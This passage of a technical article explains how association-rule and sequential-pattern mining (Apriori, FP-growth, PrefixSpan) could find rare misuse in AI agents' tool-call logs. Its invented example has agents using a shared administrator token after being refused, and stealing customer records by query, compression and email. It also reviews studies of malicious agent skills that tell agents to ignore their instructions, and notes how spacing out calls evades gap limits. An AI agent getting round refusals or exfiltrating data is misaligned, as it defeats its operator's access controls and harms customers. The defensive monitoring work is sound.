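Leverage is the share of sessions with both parts of a rule minus the share expected if the parts were unrelated. Lift divides the same two numbers. The token rule occurs in 1,500 sessions and 100 are expected, so its leverage is 1,400 sessions, or 1.4% of the log. A coincidence in one session can't have high leverage, which solves one problem with lift, but rare misuse can't have high leverage either.

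Conviction compares how often a rule would fail by chance with how often it actually fails. Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1997) introduced it in *Dynamic itemset counting and implication rules for market basket data*. It is the share of all sessions without Y, divided by the share of sessions with X that lack Y. If refusals were unrelated to the token, 97.5% of sessions with a refusal would lack the token. The actual share is 62.5%, so the conviction is 97.5 divided by 62.5, or 1.56. A value of 1 means no association, and a rule that never fails has infinite conviction. Unlike lift, conviction depends on the rule's direction, and reversing the token rule raises it to 2.4.

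| Rule in the invented log | Lift | Leverage, in sessions | Conviction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token rule | 15 | 1,400 | 1.56 |
| Email rule | 1.25 | 30 | 1.03 |
| Full-table rule | 4 | 6 | 1.02 |

The token rule ranks first on all of these measures. The full-table rule ranks ahead of the email rule by lift, but last by leverage and conviction. Its leverage is 6 sessions, the observed 8 minus the expected 2, and matches the number of thefts only by coincidence. Its conviction is low because 392 of the 400 sessions with a full-table query have no email to a never-seen domain, close to the 398 expected if the two were unrelated. Leverage and conviction would be worse than lift for finding these thefts.

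### Apriori on a five-session log

The measures are easy to calculate for one rule, but a log allows far too many rules to try them all. Each item can be in the first part of a rule, in the second part or in neither, which gives 3^d arrangements for d items. *Association Analysis* subtracts those with an empty part, which leaves 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 rules. Six items allow 602 rules and, by our calculation, 20 items allow almost 3.5 billion.

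Agrawal and Srikant's algorithm, Apriori, avoids most of this work by using a property of support. Every session that contains a whole pattern also contains each of its parts, so the whole pattern cannot occur in more sessions than any one part. If any part is below the minimum support, the whole pattern must be too, and the miner can prune it, meaning discard it without counting it.

A small invented log illustrates the calculations. In session 4, the agent steals customer records. It queries them, compresses them, emails them out and deletes the compressed copy.

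| Session in the toy log | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | query, email, read |
| 2 | query, email, read |
| 3 | query, compress, read |
| 4 | query, compress, email, delete |
| 5 | email, read |

Suppose the minimum support is two sessions. On its first pass, Apriori counts single items. Query, email and read each occur in four sessions and compress occurs in two, so Apriori keeps all four items. Delete occurs only in session 4, so Apriori discards it and never counts any combination that includes it.

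In the second pass, the miner forms all six pairs of the four remaining items and counts the sessions that contain each pair. Query with email, query with read, and email with read each occur in three sessions. Query with compress occurs in two. Compress with email and compress with read each occur in only one, so the miner discards them.

The third pass starts with a step that Agrawal and Srikant call the join, which combines pairs into sets of three. The miner keeps items in a fixed order, here query, compress, email, read, and joins two pairs when they share their first item. This order only prevents the miner from building the same set twice and has nothing to do with the order of the calls. The join produces three candidates:

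- query, compress and email
- query, compress and read
- query, email and read

Before counting the candidate sets of three, the miner checks whether all the pairs inside each one survived the second pass. It prunes the set of query, compress and email because the pair of compress and email was discarded. It also prunes the set of query, compress and read. The remaining set, query, email and read, occurs in sessions 1 and 2, which is the minimum required. A single set of three cannot form a set of four, so the search ends.

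Apriori counted 12 of the 31 possible combinations of the five items. It never counted the theft pattern, because compressing a file and sending an email occurred together only once.

The last step turns the surviving sets into rules. For each set, the miner splits the items into a first and second part in every possible way and calculates the confidence from counts it already has. With a minimum confidence of 60%, the toy log produces ten rules. Nine of them have a lift below 1, because query, email and read each occur in 80% of the sessions and confidence tends to be high for such common items. The exception is "compress → query", with a confidence of 100% and a lift of 1.25.

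### Pruning in the large log

With a minimum support of 1%, or 1,000 sessions, Apriori would miss the thefts in the large invented log at two points. Query, compress and external email each meet the minimum, and so do the three pairs they form. The miner therefore counts the set of three, finds it in 150 sessions and discards it. Full-table queries and emails to never-seen domains are each below the minimum, so the miner discards both items on the first pass. It never counts the 8 sessions that contain both, so it cannot calculate their lift of 4. Sorting the output by lift instead of confidence would not help, because the full-table rule is not in the output.

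Confidence can't be used for pruning in the same way, because adding a condition to a rule can raise or lower it. If the six thefts were labelled, the rule "full-table query → theft" would have a confidence of only 1.5%. Adding the never-seen domain as a condition would raise it to 75%, but a miner that had discarded the short rule would never reach this useful one. Adding a query to "compress → email", however, lowers its confidence from 22% to 12.5%. The miner therefore has to limit the search by support and apply confidence afterwards.

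The original 1993 algorithm also used support to avoid counting some combinations, but it built its candidates while reading the transactions, by extending the frequent sets found in each transaction with other items from it. This made it count many combinations that turned out to be too rare. Apriori builds its candidates from the results of the previous pass before it reads the log again. In Agrawal and Srikant's tests, Apriori was about three times as fast as earlier algorithms on small problems and more than ten times as fast on large ones.

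FP-growth is often faster still. It reads the log once to count the items and again to build a tree, in which sessions that begin with the same items share a branch. If the items in the toy log are added in the order query, email, read, compress, sessions 1 and 2 follow the same path, which the tree stores once with a count of 2. To find patterns with compress, the program looks only at the two paths that contain it. Query is on both paths and each of the other items is on only one, so query and compress are the only qualifying pair that includes compress.

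*Association Analysis* reports that FP-growth can be several orders of magnitude faster than Apriori on some data, although it slows down a lot when sessions have little in common and the tree has many branches. A company with a large log might well prefer it. But with the same minimum support, FP-growth finds the same patterns as Apriori, so it would also miss the thefts.

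## Mining ordered sequences of calls

Apriori and FP-growth ignore the order of calls. They treat an agent that reads a password file and then sends a message the same as one that sends the message first, although the message can contain a password from the file only if the agent reads the file first.

Sequential pattern mining keeps the order of the calls. In the invented log, 150 sessions contain a query, a compression and an email, and this method picks out the 90 in which the calls occur in that order. If each call occurred once per session and the order were random, a sixth of the 150 sessions, or 25, would have this order. People who send an approved export also query the records, compress them and then email them, so the excess is not a sign of theft.

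The other 60 sessions are not necessarily safe. An agent that queried the records, sent an email and then compressed a file could have emailed the records uncompressed. All six thefts are among the 90, but an analyst who did not know this should also look for the shorter pattern of a query followed by an email.

### Subsequences and unbroken runs

To treat a session as a sequence, the analyst lists its items in call order. A pattern is a subsequence of the session if deleting some of the calls, without reordering the rest, leaves the pattern. For example, the session "query, read, compress, read, email" contains "query, compress, email" but not "email, query". In symbols, a pattern a₁, a₂, … aₙ is a subsequence of a session b₁, b₂, … bₘ if there are positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₙ at which the session's items match the pattern's.

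*Mining Sequential Patterns by Pattern-Growth* (Pei, Han and colleagues, 2004) uses a more general definition in which each position can hold a set of items. This suits calls that an agent sends in one batch, because a query and an email in the same position do not count as "query, then email".

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive calls. For example, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) counts runs of four actions in the logs of coding agents. Runs are easy to count, but a single extra call breaks them. The five-call session above does not contain the run "query, compress, email" because the agent read a file between the steps. An attacker could add such a call on purpose, and an agent may well add one by accident.

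### PrefixSpan on four sessions

Pei and colleagues' PrefixSpan algorithm finds every subsequence that reaches the minimum support, with or without other calls in between. It builds each pattern from the first call onwards. Once it has found a frequent beginning, or prefix, it searches only what follows that prefix in each session.

The four sessions below are invented and separate from the large log. The minimum support is two sessions.

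| Session | Calls in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | query, compress, email |
| 2 | query, read, compress, email |
| 3 | email, query, compress |
| 4 | read, email, delete |

The program starts by counting single items. Email occurs in four sessions, query and compress in three each, and read in two. Delete occurs in only one, so the program discards it.

The program then projects the log on the prefix "query", keeping only what follows the first query in each session. Session 1 leaves "compress, email", session 2 leaves "read, compress, email" and session 3 leaves "compress". Session 4 has no query and drops out. Compress occurs in three of these remainders, email in two and read in one, so the program has found two longer patterns: "query, compress" with a support of three and "query, email" with a support of two.

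Next, the program projects the remainders on "query, compress". Only "email" is left in sessions 1 and 2, and nothing is left in session 3, so "query, compress, email" is a pattern with a support of two. Nothing follows "email" in either session, so this branch of the search ends and the program returns to the other prefixes.

| Prefix | What follows it in each session | Patterns found, with support |
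|---|---|---|
| query | 1: compress, email; 2: read, compress, email; 3: compress | query, compress (3); query, email (2) |
| query, compress | 1: email; 2: email; 3: nothing | query, compress, email (2) |
| query, email | 1: nothing; 2: nothing | none |
| compress | 1: email; 2: email; 3: nothing | compress, email (2) |
| email | 1: nothing; 2: nothing; 3: query, compress; 4: nothing | none |
| read | 2: compress, email; 4: email | read, email (2) |

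Including the four single items, the search finds nine patterns. Apriori would also count session 3, where the agent sent the email first, and so would give the set of query, compress and email a support of three. A program that counted only unbroken runs would find "query, compress, email" only in session 1 and discard the pattern.

### GSP and episode mining

Srikant and Agrawal presented an earlier algorithm, GSP, in *Mining Sequential Patterns*. It works much like Apriori but builds ordered candidates. The four frequent items in the small log give 16 ordered pairs, including repeats such as "query, query", and eight of the 16 never occur. PrefixSpan doesn't count those eight because it only considers items it finds in the remainders. Pei and colleagues calculate that 1,000 frequent items would give GSP 1,499,500 candidates of length two, including pairs that share a position.

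PrefixSpan was faster than GSP in most of their tests, but it is no longer the fastest method. *A Survey of Sequential Pattern Mining* (Fournier-Viger, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports that CM-Spade, which stores a list of the positions where each item occurs, can be more than ten times as fast as PrefixSpan. As with Apriori and FP-growth, the faster algorithm finds the same patterns.

Episode mining starts from one long stream of events instead of many sessions. Mannila, Toivonen and Verkamo developed it in *Discovery of Frequent Episodes in Event Sequences* (1997) for telephone networks that produced thousands of alarms a day. An episode is a group of events in a set order, in any order, or in a mixture of the two, such as two alarms in either order followed by a third. The method slides a window of fixed duration along the stream and calculates the share of windows that contain the episode.

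A sliding window could suit an agent that runs for weeks without a clear break, but it counts pairs of calls more often when they are close together. If a ten-minute window moves forward one minute at a time, a query and an email one minute apart are counted nine times as often as a pair nine minutes apart. If several agents' calls were in the same stream, the program could also pair one agent's query with another agent's email. Sessions are a better unit if the log records them.

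### Sequential rules

A sequential rule X → Y means that the items in X are followed by the items in Y. Fournier-Viger and colleagues define its confidence as the number of sequences in which X comes before Y, divided by the number that contain X. In the four-session log, the rule "query and compress → email" has a confidence of two out of three, or 67%, and "email → query" has one out of four, or 25%.

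The definition solves a problem with the token rule in the large invented log. The association rule "shared token → permission denied" had a confidence of 60%, even though the agents used the token after the refusal. A sequential rule in that direction would count only sessions in which a refusal followed the token, and there may be few or none. The rule "permission denied → shared token" keeps its confidence of 37.5%. This order fits the explanation that agents use the token because the system refused them, but it doesn't prove it, since some might have used the token anyway.

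In this kind of rule, the items within X can occur in any order, which can help find rare misuse. Suppose that in ten sessions, agents read a customer list and a price list and then improperly email both. They read the customer list first in five sessions and the price list first in the other five. A sequential pattern miner would find two three-step patterns, each with a support of five. A sequential rule would combine them and have a support of ten.

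### How large a gap to allow

A maximum gap limits how far apart two neighbouring steps of a pattern can be. It can be measured in time or, as in *Sequence Mining under Multiple Constraints*, by the number of positions between the steps. Srikant and Agrawal give the example of a book club that does not care whether a customer buys the next book in a series three years later. In their small sample, two customers bought *Ringworld* and later *Ringworld Engineers*, one after 14 days and the other after 49. A maximum gap of 30 days reduces the pattern's support from two to one, which is below their minimum support.

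The same thing can happen to a theft. Suppose that the 90 sessions with the ordered chain in the invented log divide as follows.

| Other calls allowed between neighbouring steps | Sessions with the chain | Thefts | Harmless sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Up to 3 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Up to 10 | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| Any number | 90 | 6 | 84 |

If the analyst allows no other calls between the steps, the miner misses five of the six thefts. An attacker who knew the limit could evade it by having the agent read a few harmless files between the steps. With no limit, the miner finds the last theft, but it also returns 34 more harmless sessions than it does with a gap of up to ten calls. In many of these, the agent might have looked up a customer in the morning and emailed somebody about something else in the afternoon.

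Without a limit, order also means less as sessions get longer. If an agent makes five queries and sends five emails in random order, at least one query comes before an email unless all the emails come first. Only one of the 252 ways to arrange the ten calls by type puts all the emails first, so the pattern "query, then email" appears by chance in 99.6% of such sessions. It would therefore be common among coding agents with a hundred calls per session, even if the calls were unrelated.

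A maximum gap also complicates pruning. Suppose the limit is five minutes and an agent queries the records at 9:00, compresses them at 9:04 and emails them at 9:08. The session contains the full chain, because each step is within five minutes of the last, but it does not contain "query, then email", because those calls are eight minutes apart. The longer pattern can therefore have more support than the shorter one, so GSP checks only the shorter patterns that any session with the full chain must also contain, such as "query, compress" and "compress, email".

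PrefixSpan also needs a change to enforce a maximum gap between calls. If an agent makes queries at 9:00 and 9:30 and sends an email at 9:31, only the later query is close enough to the email, so a program that checks only the first query would miss the pattern. An analyst who adds a maximum gap to existing software should test it on a session like this.

### Span and repeated calls

A maximum span limits the distance from the first step of a pattern to the last. It is useful because the gaps between steps add up. If up to ten other calls can fall between neighbouring steps, a three-step chain can stretch over 23 calls and a five-step chain over 45. A maximum span of 25 calls would still allow all of these three-step chains but would exclude any five-step chain that stretches over more than 25 calls.

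A pattern's support normally counts each session only once, so one agent stuck in a loop can't make its behaviour look common. But a pattern can contain the same item more than once, so "permission denied, shared token" and "permission denied, permission denied, permission denied, shared token" are separate patterns. An agent that tries the token only after three refusals may need a different fix from one that tries it after the first.

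### The number of patterns

Allowing gaps makes the search much larger. A session of 30 distinct calls has only 28 unbroken runs of three calls and 27 of four. If other calls can come in between, it has 4,060 ordered triples and 27,405 ordered quadruples. A session of n distinct calls contains n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) patterns of length k, one for each way to choose k positions. Adding up all lengths gives 2ⁿ − 1 patterns, or more than a billion for 30 calls.

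A high minimum support excludes most of these patterns, but lowering it to find rare misuse lets in many more. Fournier-Viger and colleagues mention the extreme case of two identical sequences of 100 items, which can contain about 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. An automated task that ran twice in exactly the same way could leave a similar pair of sequences in a tool-call log. With a minimum support of two, no computer could list all the patterns.

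One solution is to list only closed patterns. A pattern is closed if no longer pattern that contains it has the same support. If the log contained only the two identical sessions, it would have just one closed pattern, the full list of 100 calls. In the four-session log, four of the nine patterns are closed:

- email (4)
- query, compress (3)
- read, email (2)
- query, compress, email (2)

The analyst can use this list to work out the other five patterns and their support. "Query", for instance, must have a support of three because that is the highest support of any closed pattern containing it.

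Keeping only maximal patterns shortens the list further. A pattern is maximal if every longer pattern that contains it falls below the minimum support. In the small log, only "read, email" and "query, compress, email" are maximal. In an example from Fournier-Viger and colleagues, four sequences contain 29 patterns, of which 16 are closed and 10 are maximal.

A list of maximal patterns leaves out how often shorter patterns occur, which matters for judging how widespread a misuse is. Suppose agents in the large invented log read a customer file after using the token in 1,100 of the 1,500 sessions with the token pattern. With a minimum support of 1,000, the maximal list would leave out "permission denied, shared token" and show only the longer pattern, so the analyst might think the problem affected 1,100 sessions. The closed list would show both patterns, so closed patterns are the better default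 for this work, even though there are more of them.

### Whether the data moved

The order of calls can rule out some data thefts, but it can't confirm one. An agent that looks up a customer and later emails a colleague about lunch makes its calls in the same order as an agent that steals the customer's data by email. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs to know whether data returned by one call went into a later call, a connection called a data-flow link.

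*ChainFuzzer* (2026), a paper on security flaws in chains of tools, distinguishes direct links from indirect ones. In a direct link, a later call uses part of an earlier call's result as an argument. In an indirect link, one tool stores the data, for example in a file, and another tool retrieves it. The thefts in the invented log could easily use indirect links. For example, the agent could save the query's result to a file, compress it and attach the archive to an email. The email's arguments might then contain the archive's name but none of the customers' names, so the analyst would have to follow the files from one call to the next.

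Most logs do not record these links directly. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that a chronological log obscures how calls depend on each other. Their system turns the log into a graph that connects each call to the data it used and produced, then aligns the graphs of several sessions to find recurring structures. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, recommends recording where each argument came from and which later steps used each result.

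Without such records, a program can search for matching text. Zavrak links two calls if the first 50 characters of one result appear in the arguments of a later call. It also links them if the arguments contain any of the result's first five words that is longer than four characters. The program skips results longer than 1,000 characters to avoid false matches. That is reasonable for ordinary calls, but a full-table query would usually return much more text, so the largest thefts would be among the hardest to link. Compressing or encrypting the data would also hide a match. The method does not work if the log leaves out results, as many do.

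Text can also match when no data moved between the calls. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses a language model to check possible links, and counts a link as real only if the value first became available through the earlier call. If a user gives the agent a customer's address, and the address then appears in both a query result and an email, the match isn't evidence of a link because the agent already had the address. The model is also instructed to reject coincidental matches on values such as common dates and status codes.

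There is little evidence yet on how much these links improve detection. In Zavrak's tests on RAS-Eval, the best network that used links between calls had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.896 for a simpler network without them. A method based on decision trees reached 0.975 using the content of the calls and no links. But most of the attacks in these tests altered that content, so the tests provide little evidence about thefts that combine ordinary calls.

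For such thefts, the analyst could add an item like "email containing query results" and mine it with the others. This would distinguish the theft from the email about lunch, but not from an approved export, which also sends customer data out of the company.

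## Reading the recurring patterns: what published studies have found

Researchers have searched for recurring patterns in coding agents' work, IT incidents and malicious software. Bouzenia and Pradel compared the sequences of actions coding agents took in successful and failed tasks. In *Incident Memory* (2026), Agrawal and Babu looked for the usual steps in resolving IT incidents.

Two other studies are more closely related to misuse. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) mined malicious Python packages. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which attack techniques occur together in malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI agents).

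| Study | Data | Item | Pattern | Minimum support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | 120 tasks by three coding agents | One of 8 kinds of action | Four actions in a row | None |
| Agrawal and Babu | 23,110 IT incidents | One of 9 actions | Ordered steps, with gaps | 3 incidents of the same type |
| Ryan and colleagues | 370 malicious packages | One of 47 indicators of malice | Two indicators in a row | 2 packages |
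| Liu and colleagues | 157 malicious skills | One of 13 attack techniques | Two techniques in any order | None |

### Failed tasks and routine work

Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 bug-fixing tasks from each of three agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. Each agent had succeeded on about ten of its tasks. The researchers sorted the actions into kinds such as exploring files, generating a fix and running tests, and left out the 8.3% of actions that did not fit. They tried sequences of four, five and six actions and chose four because that length gave the most recurring patterns.

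In successful tasks, agents mixed exploring, explaining, fixing and testing, while in failed tasks they tended to repeat themselves. When RepairAgent failed, it often generated one new fix after another, and OpenHands often cycled through exploring and searching. RepairAgent repeated the previous action unchanged in 11.3% of consecutive action pairs in failed tasks, compared with 5.3% in successful ones.

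It's hard to tell whether repetition makes a task fail or a hard task makes an agent repeat itself. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 steps, so it will accumulate failed fixes on any bug it can't solve, whatever the reason. Its failed tasks averaged 40 steps, compared with 22 for successful ones. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their results do not establish a cause.

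The sample is also too small for finding rare patterns, a limitation noted in the paper. A pattern that occurs in one task out of a thousand would have only an 11% chance of appearing in 120 tasks. AutoCodeRover's tasks averaged six steps, so a typical one contains only three overlapping runs of four consecutive actions.

Agrawal and Babu had far more data, from a public log of incidents that a company managed with ServiceNow, a program for handling IT requests. They grouped the incidents by the measurement that triggered the alert, the direction and size of the change, and the time of the week. Within each group, they used PrefixSpan to find ordered patterns in the resolved incidents, with a minimum support of three incidents and a minimum confidence of 60%. The longest qualifying pattern became the group's "playbook". In their example, the playbook for slow payments is to check the services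 that payments depend on, check the data format, undo the latest software release, and then recheck the measurements.

One study mined 16,176 incidents for playbooks and tested them on 6,934 others. It found 39 playbooks, with an average of 3.8 steps. In 75.1% of the test incidents, a whole playbook appeared in the right order, and another 9.2% matched a large part of one. These add up to the paper's headline figure of 84.3% coverage.

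This suggests that most incident work is routine, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the log has only nine kinds of action and other actions can come between a playbook's steps. High coverage also wouldn't mean that an agent's sessions were safe. If an agent completed a normal task and copied a customer file along the way, the session would still count as covered because it would contain the whole playbook.

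The paper attributes about half of the uncovered 15.7% to incident types with fewer than three training examples, which was too few to mine, and the other half to incidents that had several causes and combined steps from more than one playbook. The first half would be about 540 test incidents, but the paper also reports that only 0.3% of test incidents, or about 21, belonged to a group without a playbook. Any type with fewer than three examples should be in that 0.3%, so the two figures conflict, and it is unclear how many incidents the minimum support of three examples excluded.

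Agrawal and Babu also looked for actions that were unusually common in slow incidents. They found 94, and incidents that contained them took ten times as long to resolve on average. As with RepairAgent's repeated fixes, the actions may result from the difficulty of the incidents. Staff probably try more things when an incident is hard, and hard incidents take longer anyway.

### Patterns inside known attacks

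Ryan and colleagues randomly selected their 370 packages from 9,536 that security researchers and others had already identified as malicious. They read the code and marked 2,962 places where it contained one of 47 "indicators", such as downloading a program or deleting a file. They then listed each package's indicators by file and line number and counted adjacent pairs, including each pair only once per package.

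The mining produced 187 pairs, which Ryan and colleagues ranked by lift. The table lists their top ten and, for each pair, how many times the rarer indicator occurs across all 370 packages. That count is the maximum number of packages that can support the rule.

| First indicator | Next indicator | Lift | Occurrences of the rarer one |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Connect to a cryptocurrency mining pool | Move a file | 31.3 | 2 |
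| Turn off a website security check | Download a program | 17.4 | 6 |
| Send out a file | Delete a file | 13.3 | 15 |
| Move a file | Delete a file | 11.1 | 23 |
| Send out a file | List folders | 10.0 | 15 |
| Odd package description | Suspicious dependency | 9.7 | 29 |
| Load a module under a disguised name | Hide code by encryption | 9.4 | 29 |
| Delete a file | Move a file | 9.2 | 23 |
| Run a bundled program | Change system settings | 8.8 | 7 |
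| Write a file | Connect to a cryptocurrency mining pool | 8.2 | 2 |

Ryan and colleagues interpret the high lifts as evidence of "hard-coded" attack routines. For the top rule, they suggest that the malware connects to a mining pool and then moves itself into a system folder to look like a legitimate program. That may be what happened, but at most two packages support this rule, which is also the minimum support, and the same is true of the tenth rule. The most common indicators, such as suppressing error messages (384 occurrences) and running shell commands (244), do not appear in the top ten. Hahsler and Hornik found the same tendency in grocery sales, where the rules with the highest lift had support close to the minimum.

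The order of actions within each pair is also uncertain. The top ten includes both "move a file, delete a file" and the reverse. The paper explains the first as an attacker cleaning up and the second as an attacker replacing a legitimate file. Both explanations are plausible, but the order comes from the position of the code in the file, and a program can run its parts in a different order. Position is a better guide to execution order in installation scripts, which mostly run from top to bottom and contain 86% of the indicators. Tool-call logs show the order more directly because they record when each call happened.

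Liu and colleagues studied agent skills, which are closer to AI agents' tool use. A skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts that run with the user's full access rights. The team collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026, and an automatic scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They ran the flagged skills in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

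The paper's main example of a combined attack is a skill that collects credentials and sends data to an outside address. Either action could be harmless alone, since many programs read a key to log in to a service.

| Malicious skills | Send data out | Do not send data out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collect credentials | 58 | 43 |
| Do not collect credentials | 21 | 35 |

Liu and colleagues measured the association with an odds ratio. The odds of sending data out are 58 to 43 (1.35) among skills that collect credentials and 21 to 35 (0.6) among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.020, which means an association at least this strong would arise about 2% of the time if the two techniques were unrelated.

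The first group is about 1.5 times as likely to send data out, with a probability of 57% compared with 38%. The paper describes it as 2.2 times more likely, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. The lift is only 1.14 because half of all the malicious skills send data out. The association is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the result survives a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests. With the 91 possible pairs it mentions, the p-value would have to be below 0.00055.

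A stronger result is that skills rarely combine two techniques: downloading and running outside code, and telling the agent to ignore its other instructions. Only 8 skills do both, compared with the 18 we would expect if the techniques were unrelated (odds ratio 0.11, p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues conclude that there are two main types of attacker, one stealing data through code and the other taking control of the agent through written instructions. A search for frequent combinations would miss this result because the combination is unusually rare.

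The highest odds ratio in the paper, 556, comes from a single publisher, which made 85 of the 157 malicious skills by copying one template under 85 brand names. 83 of its skills both collect credentials and run outside code, compared with 5 of the other 72. The combination is therefore a good way to recognise this publisher's work, but its support of 56% is a poor measure of how common the method is among attackers. Counting publishers instead of skills would reduce those 83 cases to one. The publisher may also explain part of the split between the two types of attacker, since nearly all its skills run outside code.

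### The same pattern in a whole log

Both studies of malicious code found patterns easily because somebody had already removed nearly everything harmless. Support in these studies is the share of malicious packages or skills that contain a pattern. In an operator's log, support is the share of all sessions, and most sessions are harmless. The two measures are related by a simple formula:

Support in the whole log = (share of harmful sessions × support among them) + (share of harmless sessions × support among them)

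Collecting credentials and sending data out occur together in 58 of the 157 malicious skills, a support of 36.9%. Malicious skills make up only 0.16% of the registries, so those 58 are 0.059% of all skills. If no other skill had both techniques, a miner run on the full registries with a minimum support of 1%, or about 984 skills, would discard the combination.

Harmless skills with the same combination would raise its support but make it less useful for identifying malicious skills. For support to reach the 1% minimum, at least 926 skills from outside the confirmed group would have to match, and the 58 malicious ones would be no more than 6% of the matches. If all 4,130 skills that the scan flagged but the researchers did not confirm had both techniques, support would rise to 4.3% and the malicious share would fall to 1.4%.

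Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of those 4,130 skills and judged that 93.2% contained harmful code that had not run during the 60-second test. If that proportion holds for the rest, the registries contain about 4,000 malicious skills instead of 157. Even then, about 96% of all skills would be harmless, and their patterns would dominate the mining results.

Lift changes in the opposite direction, from 1.14 among the malicious skills to about 715 across the registries as a whole, assuming none of the other skills used either technique. Both numbers are correct, but the first comes from comparing malicious skills with one another, and the second mostly reflects how much those skills differ from all the others.

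The thefts in the invented log are diluted in the same way. The sequence of query, compression and email has 100% support among the thefts but only 0.09% in the whole log.

The items in the two studies would also be hard to reproduce from a tool-call log. Ryan and colleagues recorded a file deletion only when they judged it to be part of an attack, and one of their indicators is called "suspicious connection". A tool-call log records every deletion and every connection, without that judgement. In a pilot study, they needed 75 to 120 minutes per package to make these judgements. At that rate, all 370 packages would take about 460 to 740 hours.

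An operator with labels like these would already have found many of the harmful sessions. Mining those sessions could still help by showing what the known cases have in common and suggesting what else to search for. But the patterns would describe past misuse, and the operator would need to check each one against harmless sessions before relying on it. Detectors trained on labelled sessions need the same kind of preparation.

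### Other approaches to agent logs

Most researchers who analyse agents' logs do not use pattern mining. Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies in November 2026. We count 16 about recording logs, 27 about organising them and 47 about "mining" them, a word Wang and colleagues use for almost any analysis of a log. The table gives our count of the 47 by purpose and method.

| Purpose | Trained or language models | Fixed rules or structure | A mixture | Statistics or patterns | Total |
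|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detect abnormal behaviour | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Diagnose failures | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Assess how well a task went | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Assess security and privacy | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 23 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 47 |

Only three studies rely mainly on statistics or patterns, and none of them mines association rules or frequent sequences. One measures how much private information leaks between agents, and another calculates quality measures from records of agents' interactions. The third, FAMAS, is the closest to rule mining. It compares repeated runs of the same task and scores how suspicious each agent and action is. These scores are similar to a rule that predicts failure from an action, but they require many runs of one task and a record of which runs failed.

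The survey never mentions association rules or frequent-pattern mining, and none of its 90 studies uses either to find misuse in deployed agents' logs. The survey is incomplete because it concentrates on major conferences and journals and leaves out Bouzenia and Pradel's work. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* does use Apriori, but on reports of software faults rather than tool calls. These methods therefore seem largely untested for finding misuse in agents' logs.

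Some methods in the survey have similar aims. Process discovery combines many runs into a model of the usual steps and the variations between them. Another looks for agents stuck in a loop by checking whether the same calls recur with similar content, which helps separate a loop from useful repetition.

Unlike counting, a language model can take into account what the agent was trying to do in a session. Several studies in the survey use language models to judge a session against its task or a safety rule. However, a model that reads one session at a time won't detect that the same small breach has happened 1,500 times. Counting can find such repetition, and it takes little enough computation to run on every session. A miner could therefore find the recurring combinations, and a model or a person could read a few examples of each.

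### From a recurring pattern to a fix

An operator can act on a recurring pattern without identifying every harmful session. In 1,500 sessions of the invented log, agents use the shared administrator token after a refusal. Reading twenty or thirty of these sessions would probably show why. The operator could then change a permission, the agent's instructions or a tool.

Changing the permission is the most reliable fix, because it stops agents from reaching the token. But agents also use the token in 1,000 sessions without an earlier refusal, and some of these may be approved maintenance. The operator should check those sessions before removing access, and might give the maintenance agents their own token with narrower rights.

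The operator could also instruct agents to stop and ask a person when the system refuses them. This is quick but weaker, since an agent that ignores the instruction can still use the token. Changing the tool may help more. For example, the "permission denied" message could explain how to request access, or the database could reject the administrator token when an agent presents it.

Bouzenia and Pradel found that OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes wrote several fixes in a row without testing any of them. This was much less of a problem in RepairAgent, which requires a test after each fix. Bouzenia and Pradel also suggest checking for repeated actions while an agent is working and prompting it to try something else.

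A simple count can suggest a fix. Ryan and colleagues found 86% of malicious indicators in installation scripts, so they recommended running installations in isolation or replacing the scripts with files that can't run code. Liu and colleagues found the same 26 lines in every skill from the largest publisher, so a registry could block new copies by searching for those lines. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

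A pattern can also point to the wrong cause, so it makes sense to test a fix before applying it everywhere. Wang and colleagues' DoVer method changes the message or plan suspected of causing a failure, then reruns the rest of the task. The invented company could similarly rerun some of the refused tasks on a test system with the new error message.

After the change, the operator should mine the log again. If the company removes the token, the old pattern will disappear, but the agents might still work around refusals by using another account or copying the data from a backup. It is better to check what the agents do after a refusal in every session that has one, about 4,000 in the invented log.

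## Setting the minimum support: can a rare harmful chain pass?

With a minimum support of 1%, a miner run on the invented log keeps the pattern of using the administrator token after a refusal, but discards the more specific patterns that contain the thefts. The table shows how low the minimum must be for each pattern to pass.

| Minimum support | Sessions needed | Refusal, then token (1,500) | Query, compress and email, any order (150) | The same three in order (90) | Full-table query and never-seen domain (8) |
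|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | Kept | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |
| 0.1% | 100 | Kept | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |
| 0.05% | 50 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Discarded |
| 0.005% | 5 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Most of the ordered chain's support comes from 84 harmless sessions of ordinary work. Without them, the chain would pass only if the minimum were 6 sessions or lower. A pattern that occurs only in harmful sessions can't have more support than the share of sessions that are harmful, which is 0.006% for the thefts. So the better a pattern separates the thefts from normal work, the lower the minimum has to be to find it.

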